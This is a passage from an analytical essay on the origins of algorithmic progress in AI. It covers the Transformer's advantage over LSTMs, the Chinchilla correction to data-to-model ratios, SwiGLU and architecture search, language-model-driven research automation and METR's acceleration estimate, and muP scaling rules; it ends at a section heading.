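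A small experiment could easily have missed the effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that some innovations of this kind might do worse than the older method in small runs before overtaking it. In the study's fits, the gain was 77× in 2017 and about 1,440× in 2023, so on a log scale roughly 40% of the 2023 gain came from the growth of compute after the invention. The inventors would deserve credit for this part only if unexpected benefits count.

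### Why the advantage might grow

Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers in 2020, using the same training text and passages of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as Transformers with the same number of weights, but did worse on later tokens. Because the comparison is by number of weights, it doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain. Comparing by compute can change which model does better. In the same study, Transformers that reused their weights did slightly better than standard ones for a given number of weights, but slightly worse for a given amount of compute.

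The pattern fits the bottleneck that Bahdanau and colleagues had identified six years earlier. The LSTM's fixed-size state does not hurt performance near the start of a passage, where there is little to remember, but it limits performance later.

Two observations by Kaplan and colleagues suggest how this could produce an advantage that grows with compute. Transformers learned short-range patterns first and longer-range ones later in training, and in larger models the loss fell faster from the beginning of a passage to the end. A small run may therefore stop while the model is still learning patterns that an LSTM can learn just as well, with only larger runs getting far enough to benefit from long-range access.

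This explanation is plausible, but nobody has established it. The MIT group found a growing gap with passages of only 128 tokens, so either the bottleneck already matters over short distances or something else also contributes. Measuring the two scaling exponents separately for early and late tokens would help, because most of the difference should be in the late tokens if the explanation is right.

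General theory explains less about why LSTMs scale worse than Transformers. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws. Later theorists have mostly traced the scaling exponent to properties of the data, which gives no obvious reason for two architectures trained on the same text to differ. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained Transformers to predict random walks on graphs and found scaling laws even when the data had no power-law structure of its own. When they trained on progressively simpler versions of natural language, the exponents changed steadily. This links the exponent to the complexity of the data, but the experiments all used Transformers, so they don't explain why an LSTM would scale worse.

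### Insight, search or hardware

The argument for calling the Transformer insight-driven is that researchers had reasons to think its central idea would work before they had results. Bahdanau and colleagues had identified the fixed-size summary as a limitation. Research on gradients had shown why long paths are hard to learn, and it was clear that recurrence forces a chip to run many steps in order. Uszkoreit put these points together and pursued the idea for years despite his colleagues' doubts. Small random changes to an LSTM would probably not have led to the Transformer, because removing recurrence without adding attention leaves a network that can't connect words at all.

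Someone who credits trial and error can reply that many researchers had good reasons for their designs, but few produced a system that worked. Several groups tried different ways to avoid sequential computation, and the field kept the design that scored best, which is trial and error on a larger scale. Within Google, the reasoning had produced a model no better than an LSTM, and it took months of testing to turn it into one that broke records. Most of that work is recorded only in the phrase "countless model variants".

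A third explanation is that the Transformer won because it suited the chips that companies were already buying in large numbers, and a different kind of chip might have favored a different architecture. Better use of the chips also allowed more experiments and larger training runs, and larger runs increased the Transformer's advantage in FLOPs. The hardware may also have widened the measured gap indirectly, since researchers stopped working on LSTMs and never learned how to scale them well. But suiting the hardware, though probably necessary, wasn't enough, because ConvS2S also processed all positions in parallel and the base Transformer beat it by two points with about a third of the estimated compute.

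The hardware explanation is also compatible with insight. Uszkoreit and Shazeer understood that recurrence was poorly suited to parallel chips and chose a design to remove the mismatch. An argument about how computers work is as much a prior reason as an argument about gradients, so it counts as insight under the definition used here. They could not have known in 2017 how much money companies would later spend on such chips.

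The decision to replace recurrence with attention was therefore insight-driven, and making it work was mostly guided trial. No experiment shows how to divide the Transformer's 72% between the two. If Uszkoreit remembers the early models correctly, the idea alone gave no gain over the LSTM, and the whole gain came from later tinkering. But that tinkering depended on the idea, and years of tinkering with LSTMs had produced no comparable gain.

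## The correction of the ratio of data to model size

The second-largest gain in the MIT estimate, after the Transformer, is the 3.7× from a better balance between network size and training data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the field's largest language models had far too many weights for the amount of data they were trained on. The researchers worked out the correction from a formula they fitted to several hundred training runs, which makes it hard to classify as understanding or as trial and error. It required no new architecture or optimizer.

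### What a compute budget can buy

The usual figure of six FLOPs per weight per token consists of one multiplication and one addition to process the token, plus roughly twice as much for backpropagation. Kaplan and colleagues therefore approximated training compute as

C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. With a fixed budget, doubling the size of the network means halving the data. A network that is too small cannot represent enough of the patterns in the text, and one that is too large sees too little text to learn them, so the best size lies somewhere in between.

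Kaplan's group concluded in 2020 that the best model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73, which leaves the amount of data D to grow as C^0.27. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that both should grow as about C^0.5. Under the older rule, ten times the compute means a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data, while under the newer rule both grow by a factor of 3.2.

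DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. To test the new rule, Hoffmann's team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is a model's loss, E is the unavoidable part, A/N^α is the part due to limited size, and B/D^β is the part due to limited data. The table uses constants that Epoch AI later fitted to DeepMind's runs.

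| Model | Tokens per weight | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Making the network four times smaller raises the loss by 0.03, but the extra data lowers it by almost twice as much. According to the same formula, a model that balanced size and data well could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

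Chinchilla answered 67.6% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Some of the improvement came from changes other than the ratio of data to model size, because the team also switched from Adam to AdamW and stored the weights at higher precision in the optimizer. In a more controlled test, they trained two networks with 10²¹ FLOP each and the same batch size and learning rate. One was about the size that Kaplan's rule recommended (4.74 billion weights), and the other was about the size that their own rule recommended (2.80 billion). The smaller network finished with the lower loss.

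### Three ways of estimating the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 networks with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent for N in three ways.

| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Train each size for four different lengths, then find the size with the lowest loss at each amount of compute | 0.50 |
| Fix nine compute budgets, train a range of sizes at each, and find the size where the loss is lowest | 0.49 |
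| Fit the loss formula to all the runs and calculate the best size from it | 0.46 |

The calculation in the last row minimizes the loss while holding 6·N·D constant, which gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

Size and data should therefore grow at the same rate only if α and β are equal, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out.

The small gap between exponents of 0.46 and 0.50 matters when extrapolated. The published formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per weight, although the team had used 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the color of its point. The published formula fitted these data badly. The published confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 runs.

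One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the main cause was averaging the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit even worse. The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per weight, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) also found that the main results hold even with sizeable errors in the recorded model sizes, so the conclusion seems solid despite the flaws in part of the original analysis.

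### Why the earlier rule was wrong

Two studies in 2024 found that the learning rate schedule explains little of the difference between the Kaplan and Hoffmann results. Hoffmann's team had reasonably suspected the schedule because Kaplan's group used one designed for 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs ended before the learning rate had fallen much.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the discrepancy between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results to how Kaplan's group counted a model's weights. The group left embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, out of its count, N, because this produced cleaner trends. Embeddings are a small share of the weights in a large network, but they can be most of the weights in a small one. By Pearce and Song's formula, a network with 10 million other weights has about 10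 million in its embeddings, while one with 1.5 billion other weights has only 54 million. Between these two networks, Kaplan's count grows 150-fold and the full count only 77-fold.

Pearce and Song then simulated DeepMind's loss formula without counting embeddings, over the range of model sizes Kaplan's group used. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula implies about 0.5. To check this, they trained five networks of 0.8 to 4.6 million weights and found an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

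*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the experiments by Kaplan's group and corrected them one step at a time, using over 900 training runs. It started from an exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan's group had measured and then adjusted to 0.73 to account for batch size.

| Cumulative correction | Exponent on web text |
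|---|---|
| Reproduction of the original setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer, which turns the network's output into token probabilities | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small networks | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer and batch size for each network size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every network, which was longer than the best training length for some of the small ones. These networks needed extra data to finish the warm-up, so the estimated best amount of data was too high at small budgets. It therefore seemed to grow slowly as the budget grew, and the best network size seemed to grow fast. The large fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because it gave small networks only a few hundred steps at their best training length.

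Pearce and Song agree with Porian and colleagues about the direction of the counting error but not about its importance. Pearce and Song call it the primary cause, while in the experiments by Porian and colleagues it explains less than 40% of the total correction. Much of this disagreement comes from their different starting points, since Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73.

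### Why the error was easy to miss

These problems all shrink as networks grow, so large runs would have exposed the error, but they were too expensive for Kaplan's group to repeat at many sizes. Their advice was also reasonable in the range they tested. The table uses the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to show what their rule prescribes and the gain from switching to the best ratio. The last column repeats the calculation with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

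| Compute (FLOP) | Weights under Kaplan's rule | Tokens per weight | Gain, published constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion | 23 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 2.8 | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 0.9 | 3.7× | 2.3× |
| 10²³ | 222 billion | 0.3 | 7.3× | 3.9× |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, near the top of the range in the 2020 experiments, Kaplan's rule happens to give almost the same ratio as Chinchilla's. Above that, the ratio under Kaplan's rule falls by a factor of about 2.9 with each tenfold increase in compute. With the corrected constants, a network twice the ideal size wastes only about 15% of its compute, so the waste from following Kaplan's rule grows slowly at first and becomes serious only at budgets well beyond those tested.

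The original paper's one warning was a conflict between two of its formulas. The rule for the best use of compute had data growing as C^0.27, but another formula required data to grow as C^0.54 to prevent overfitting. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the two would conflict at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher's budget, at nearly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, was already close to that point. They conjectured that Transformers might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text, but a wrong exponent now looks like a better explanation.

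### The gain that developers actually got

The 3.7× estimate is probably too high. It relies on DeepMind's published constants, which overstate the value of data and therefore how much is lost by following Kaplan's rule. With the corrected constants, the gain at 2023 compute is about 2.3× and its log share falls from 16% to about 10%. The Transformer's share rises from 72% to 78%, because the MIT group calculated the Transformer's gain by dividing a combined figure by the gain from rebalancing.

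The assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule is also doubtful. At Gopher's compute budget, the rule as the MIT group reads it calls for about 720 billion weights and 120 billion tokens. Gopher was less than half that size and had more than twice the data. Of the five large models that Hoffmann and colleagues list, four trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, although their sizes ranged from 175 to 530 billion weights. Developers seem to have accepted the general advice to favor size without using the exact numbers. With the corrected constants, correcting the ratio would have been worth 6× in compute for a model with Gopher's compute budget that followed the rule exactly, compared with 2× for Gopher itself. The rule also did not exist before 2020, so earlier models could not have followed it.

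Today many developers deliberately train on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio calls for. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per weight is best only for minimizing the training loss at a fixed training budget. Running the model also takes compute, about 2 FLOPs per weight for each token it processes. By the corrected formula, a network half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per weight. Training would take 30% more compute, but the smaller network would save that much after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens in use, which is not many for a popular service. Meta went much further with the smallest Llama 3 model of 2024, which had 8 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight.

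This practice uses more FLOPs to reach the same loss, so it is a step backward when measured by training compute alone. Estimates of algorithmic progress that ignore the cost of running models therefore miss part of what developers gained from knowing how model size and data trade off.

The ratio also varies between datasets. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek which found that higher-quality data calls for fewer tokens per weight. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of both earlier laws and predicts the losses of a large set of newer runs more accurately than Chinchilla's does.

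### What theory can explain

Hoffmann's team justified the form of their loss formula with a theoretical argument. The size term measures how closely the best network with N weights can approximate the true probabilities of the next token, and the data term measures how far training on D tokens falls short of that best network. For simple cases, known results suggested that both terms should shrink with an exponent of about 1/2, but the fitted exponents were 0.34 and 0.28 respectively. Two exponents of 1/2 would also imply that N grows as C^0.5, so the team could have derived the right rule from the theory even though its exponents were wrong. They took the rule from the measurements instead.

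Several theories try to explain the exponents, and they disagree about what determines them. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from generic features of Transformers and don't depend on the details of the text. In their account, the loss from limited training falls as D^(−1/3) because of how softmax behaves when the right answer is nearly certain, and the losses from limited width and depth together fall as N^(−1/3). Because these exponents are equal, the optimal N grows as C^0.5. The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are close to 1/3.

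Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the data exponent from the text itself. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and a model needs a lot of data to distinguish a weak relationship from chance. Suppose that the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−b). Sampling noise in a dataset of D tokens falls as D^(−1/2), so the model can use context up to a distance of about D^(1/(2b)). If the uncertainty about the next token falls toward its minimum as n^(−g) when the context grows, the avoidable loss falls as

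D^(−g/(2b))

Both g and b can be estimated without fitting the scaling law, and the prediction closely matched experiments on short stories and Wikipedia articles. The theory covers only cases where data is the limiting factor, so it does not explain how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) also ties the data exponent to a property of the text, in its case how common the rare patterns are.

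If the exponents depend on the text, the equal growth of model size and data might be partly a coincidence. If Liu and Gore are right, equal growth follows from the architecture, but the ratio of 20 is still unexplained. In their theory, the ratio depends on two coefficients that change with the data and the network's design, and Liu and Gore call for research into what determines these coefficients.

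### Whether a scaling law counts as understanding

The best argument for calling the correction insight-driven is that the rule worked in a case nobody had tried, whereas a search can only find the best of the options it has tested. Hoffmann's fixed-budget experiments stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the team used them to choose a model for a budget almost 200 times larger, and the single model they trained at that budget beat Gopher. Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. Most people would say that physicists who knew the gas law understood something about gases.

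On the other hand, the DeepMind team found the rule by training hundreds of networks and seeing which sizes did best. They couldn't explain the exponents, and theories that might do so came later. Kaplan's law also looked precise and covered many orders of magnitude, but it misled developers when they extrapolated it. Someone who understood why it held would have been better able to see where it would fail. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about setup and fitting can significantly change a study's conclusions, which is a reason for caution about any law that rests on the fit alone.

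Under the definition used here, the correction is mostly insight-driven, because inspecting how networks behave counts as insight and DeepMind derived Chinchilla's ratio of data to model size from measurements before training it. If insight required an explanation, the correction would count as search-driven. Explaining Kaplan's error would qualify as insight under either definition, but that explanation came two years after developers had the gain. Pearce and Song's version of it needed almost no new training runs, but it started from the loss formula that DeepMind's large sweep had produced, so it doesn't show that careful analysis could have replaced the sweep.

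## Small architecture changes and automated search

DeepMind's researchers used their training runs to derive a rule for dividing a compute budget. In other work, the innovation itself came from trials in which a person or a program kept whichever variant scored best. Researchers have since retested much of this work and found that most of the gains were small or absent.

### Swish and the gated layers

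For years the usual activation function was the ReLU, max(0, x). Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, looked for a better one by machine. Their program assembled candidates from simple mathematical operations, trained a small image classifier with each and used its accuracy as the score. Where there were too many combinations to try, a second network proposed candidates and learned from the scores. The team named the best function Swish:

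f(x) = x·σ(βx)

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant or an adjustable number. Swish did better than ReLU even in networks whose designers had tuned every other setting for ReLU. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in one small network and 0.6 in a larger one.

Finding Swish probably didn't require a search. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls it the first activation function to come from an automated search, but credits the version with β = 1 to Stefan Elfwing and colleagues, who had proposed it without a search earlier in 2017. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had published the GELU, which has almost the same curve. They derived it from the idea of dropping inputs at random, with lower values more likely to be dropped. Later searches gave no stronger evidence that automation was needed. *Optimizing Neural Networks through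 Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization* (2023) mentions a genetic algorithm whose functions did no better than two hand-designed ones.

Language models use Swish mostly in combination with a gate. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared the Transformer's ordinary feedforward layer with several gated versions, including one he called SwiGLU:

ReLU layer: max(0, x·W)·W₂

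SwiGLU layer: (Swish(x·W) ⊙ x·V)·W₂

Here x is the list of numbers for one token; W, V and W₂ are tables of weights; and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The gated layer computes two lists and multiplies them, so that one controls how much of the other gets through, as in an LSTM. This requires three tables of weights instead of two, so Shazeer reduced the layer's width by a third to keep the amount of computation the same.

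A year later, Narang, Chung and colleagues, including Shazeer, repeated the comparison as part of a much larger test in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). The losses in the two columns come from different training setups, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Activation function | Gated? | Loss, Shazeer | Loss, Narang and colleagues |
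|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| GELU | No | 1.679 | 1.838 |
| Swish | No | 1.683 | 1.847 |
| None | Yes | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| ReLU | Yes | 1.645 | 1.803 |
| GELU | Yes | 1.633 | 1.792 |
| Swish (SwiGLU) | Yes | 1.636 | 1.789 |

On its own, Swish did slightly worse than ReLU in both studies. A gate with no activation function gave 71% of SwiGLU's improvement in the first study and 82% in the second. Inside the gate, the hand-derived GELU did as well as Swish, within the noise. So the automated search that found Swish contributed very little to SwiGLU, and most of the benefit came from the multiplication.

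The multiplication is older and had a more principled origin. Yann Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units for convolutional language models in 2016. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), they wanted to improve gradient flow, and the early success of gating goes back to the LSTM. But that reasoning did not predict that gates would help in a Transformer's feedforward layer, which already has a residual connection around it. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success of his variants, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still describes the theoretical reasons for this success as poorly understood, and proposes its own explanation.

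SwiGLU therefore came from guided trial and error. Shazeer took a technique that had worked elsewhere, tried it with several activation functions and reported the scores. SwiGLU is now standard in large language models, although in the MIT ablations it reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.17.

### Most published changes did not transfer

SwiGLU was one of the few successes in the larger test. Narang and colleagues built a Transformer with 223 million weights and changed one thing at a time, keeping the training settings fixed. Of the 51 variants in their results, fifteen reached a lower loss than the baseline, and only eight lowered it by more than 0.02. Five of the eight were gated layers. The other three, including two mixture-of-experts designs, had far more weights than the baseline.

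To check whether the failures came from bad implementation, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it was correct. To check whether the changes needed different settings, they tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. They concluded that many changes probably work only in the code and on the tasks for which their inventors developed them. Fixed settings favor the baseline, especially over designs that differ a lot from it, but a change has to work with those settings to be adopted easily.

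Ideas from theory did no better than these products of trial and error. Günter Klambauer and colleagues designed the SELU activation function using a long mathematical proof that signals keep a steady size as they pass through the network. SELU had the highest loss of all the activation functions tested, at 1.948. Fixup, which rescales the starting weights to prevent vanishing and exploding gradients, had a loss of 2.067. Both solve a problem that normalization had already largely solved in the baseline, so the theory behind them may be correct but of little use there.

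Newer changes have fared similarly in larger models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested 20 changes proposed since the first study, in a network with 1.2 billion weights. Only two passed a statistical test that allowed for the number of changes tried. With one of those two, training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion weights. When many groups try many variants, some will score well by luck, so a count of published improvements exaggerates what the search has found.

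### How automated architecture search works

An automated search has three parts. The search space defines which networks are possible, for example every way of connecting a given set of layers. The proposer picks the next candidate. The score, usually the candidate's accuracy or loss after a short training run, guides the proposer toward better picks. In an early example from 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le trained 12,800 networks, using 800 chips in parallel, to design one image classifier.

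In 2019 Google researchers applied the method to the Transformer. Their search started from the 2017 design and improved it by random mutation and selection. The result, the Evolved Transformer, beat the original on translation in their own tests. In the tests by Narang and colleagues, its loss was higher than the baseline's (1.863 against 1.838) and its training steps were slower, although it used about 11% fewer operations.

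Two of the same researchers then worked with a group led by David So on a more ambitious search, described in *Primer* (2021). The earlier search had rearranged ready-made layers, while the new one rewrote the Transformer as a program of basic operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications, and mutated that program. A mutation could delete an operation, insert one or change an operation's inputs. Each candidate trained on text for a fixed time, and the programs with the lowest loss produced the next generation.

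The winning program needed less than half the compute of a Transformer to reach the same quality on the search task. The group reported that it used up to 4× less compute than an older Transformer on other tasks. They then removed the program's changes one at a time and found two that helped most consistently. One adds a small convolution after the queries, keys and values, which mixes each token's numbers with those of its neighbors. The other squares the output of the ReLU.

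Squaring has a simple connection to Shazeer's gates. If the two tables W and V in a gated ReLU layer are the same, the layer computes

max(0, a)·a = max(0, a)²

where a = x·W. The search had found a cheaper form of the same multiplication. NVIDIA has used squared ReLU in some of its Nemotron models, and Karpathy uses it in nanochat. The convolution has spread less widely, and most developers have kept SwiGLU and ordinary attention. If Primer's 2× saving held at every scale and multiplied with the other gains, adding it to the MIT total would give it a log share of 8%. That is a large gain for one search.

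### Whether search beats random choice

The proposer is what makes a search intelligent, so an obvious test is to replace it with random choice. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar did this on two standard problems. Random search found a network at least as good as those from leading methods on the language problem, and came close on the image problem. Kaicheng Yu and colleagues reported the same year that leading methods did about as well on average as random choice. One reason they found was a common shortcut in which all candidates share one set of weights to reduce training. Sharing weights made the rankings of candidates so inaccurate that the proposers were learning from misleading scores.

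The result depends on how accurate the scores are. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google trained every candidate separately, which took far more compute. In their comparison, both evolution and reinforcement learning clearly beat random search.

Random search can do well only if the search space is full of good networks, and people design the space. The best example is in image classification, where the 44× gain since AlexNet ends with EfficientNet-B0, a network found by automated search in 2019. The best earlier network, designed by hand, had reached 25×, so EfficientNet-B0 added a factor of about 1.8, or 15% of the total gain on a log scale. This may be the largest share of any headline estimate that came from automated search. But the search chose among building blocks that researchers had developed for earlier networks, including residual connections, so the 15% is partly due to their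 work.

### Language models that propose changes

In newer systems, a language model proposes the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs, uses Gemini models to rewrite the best ones and runs each new version to score it. One of its discoveries made a matrix operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. Like FlashAttention, this reduces training time but not the number of FLOPs.

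Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, is much simpler. 新浪网's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026) describes a 630-line script that lets a language model edit training code, run a five-minute experiment and keep the change if the result improves. Karpathy left it working on a small nanochat network for about two days. By his account, it tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them (3%) lowered the loss. These also helped in a network with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a 1.12× speedup.

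ASI-Arch, published in 2025 by Yixiu Liu and colleagues, searched for alternatives to attention that need less compute. It ran 1,773 experiments and kept 106 designs that beat its baselines, most of them narrowly and in small models. The group also had a language model sort the ideas by origin. About half came from the human research literature available to the system, about 38% from analysis of its own earlier experiments, and about 10% from neither. Among the 106 best designs, about 45% of the ideas came from analysis. The sorting is rough, but it suggests that learning from earlier results helped more than inventing ideas from scratch.

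On a similar task with a human record, the best of 18 models closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and that record, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

Public experiments like these use small networks and modest budgets. The best evidence from inside a large developer is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports.

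They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration.

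A doubling of overall progress would imply a larger speed-up in algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that effective compute also depends on training compute, whose growth METR does not consider responsible for the acceleration. If algorithms normally supply a share s of the growth in effective compute, and only they accelerate, they have to advance faster by a factor of

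m = 1 + 1/s

to double the total. At the 56% to 62% implied by recent estimates, m is 2.6 to 2.8, which agrees with Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3.

Cotra next estimates how much more research labor would produce the faster algorithmic progress. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and she assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each. Algorithms that advance two to three times as fast then require four to nine times as much labor. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates roughly 10×. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12×. The agreement is weak evidence, because each step of her estimate rests on a rounded assumption and self-reports of this kind are unreliable.

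The share due to AI is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy them more compute for experiments. Counting that compute as a separate cause brings AI's share below 50%. Whether to count it separately is partly a matter of definition, since the company would have had less reason to buy it without the faster researchers.

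*nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a different objection to the assessment, about timing. It notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI began training models to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's later jump might be the same one-time gain. This explanation fits the public scores well. METR's staff also thought that causes other than AI had contributed in late 2025, but considered AI the main cause by October 2026. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as potentially useful to competitors.

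The redactions also hide what the new algorithms are and how Anthropic found them, the details that matter most for explaining where algorithmic progress comes from. The index would look the same whether a doubling came from running many more trials or from understanding the models better.

### Cheaper trials or new hypotheses

Primer's search changed programs at random, so no one had a reason for any change before it was tested. A language model is trained on the research literature and can generate reasons for its changes. In one of autoresearch's successful trials, the agent found that the attention scores lacked an adjustable scale, which left attention too spread out. This was a plausible fault, and the agent fixed it, as a human researcher might. Many of the other successes were better values for existing settings, such as those of the optimizer.

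However, a language model can write a convincing reason for almost any change, and roughly 680 of the 700 changes failed. A fair test would compare the model's success rate with that of random edits to the same code. These systems at least leave a complete log of each change they tried and the reason given for it.

Developers report that current models are better at testing ideas than at choosing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in judging which goals to pursue. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* concludes that it can't, based on early results from a test of innovation. Some systems aim to get better at choosing ideas. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that reads a network's internal state during training,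 diagnoses what the network is failing to learn and changes the data, the optimizer or the architecture in response. If the diagnosis really guides the change, the agent is doing the inspection itself, and the resulting innovations would be insight-driven.

The gains from search alone have been small compared with the largest algorithmic gains. If autoresearch's 1.12× is treated as a saving in compute, matching the Transformer's 352× would take about 50 successive rounds of the same size, and later rounds usually find less. This may be partly because of how a search scores its candidates. Five-minute runs favor changes that help small networks immediately, so a search that relies on them would discard an innovation that helps only at scale.

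## Scaling rules and optimizers derived from mathematics

Small experiments are useful only if their results carry over to large networks, but often even the best learning rate does not. Researchers used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to derive maximal update parametrization, or muP, a rule for adjusting a network's settings as it grows. muP and Muon, an optimizer from 2024, are the two best recent candidates for gains that came from theory.

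### What goes wrong when a network gets wider

The width of a network is the number of values that each layer passes to the next. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that has one input x, n units in the middle and one output:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + v_n·u_n)·x

The u's are the weights into the middle units and the v's are the weights out of them. Standard practice is to start the u's with variance 1 and the v's with variance 1/n. The products then have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output starts at about the same size as x at any width.

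The first training step upsets this balance. The gradient for each v is proportional to the matching u, and the reverse, so with a learning rate of 1 the new weights are v + θu and u + θv, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term

θ·(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_n²)·x

Squares cannot cancel, so this term grows in proportion to n. If a developer widens the network from 256 to 8,192 units and keeps the learning rate the same, the first step changes the output about 32 times as much.

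In a Transformer, the output and the attention scores blow up with width, but the embeddings change by the same amount at every width. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network enough to control the output therefore leaves the embeddings of a very wide network almost untrained.

muP keeps the values in each layer, and the changes that a training step makes to them, about the same size as the network widens. For Adam, a short argument gives the main part of the rule. Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient. In a layer with n inputs, the effects of these n moves add up instead of cancelling, so the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. The table shows what the full rule prescribes when the width doubles.

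| Part of the network | Variance of starting weights | Learning rate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Halved | Halved |
| Output layer | Quartered | Halved |

muP also corrects the Transformer's attention formula, which divides each score by √d_k. That scaling is right only at the start of training, when queries and keys are independent. Training correlates them, which makes the scores grow in proportion to d_k, so muP divides by d_k instead.

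Theory clearly came first here. Greg Yang and Edward Hu had already derived muP by asking how to scale a network so that it still learns useful features as its width goes to infinity. *Tensor Programs V* presents the method as the first major practical application of the earlier theoretical papers in its series. Practitioners had found part of the answer through experience, as when OpenAI lowered the learning rate for larger versions of GPT-3, but they had no rule for individual layers.

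### The test on a GPT-3-sized model

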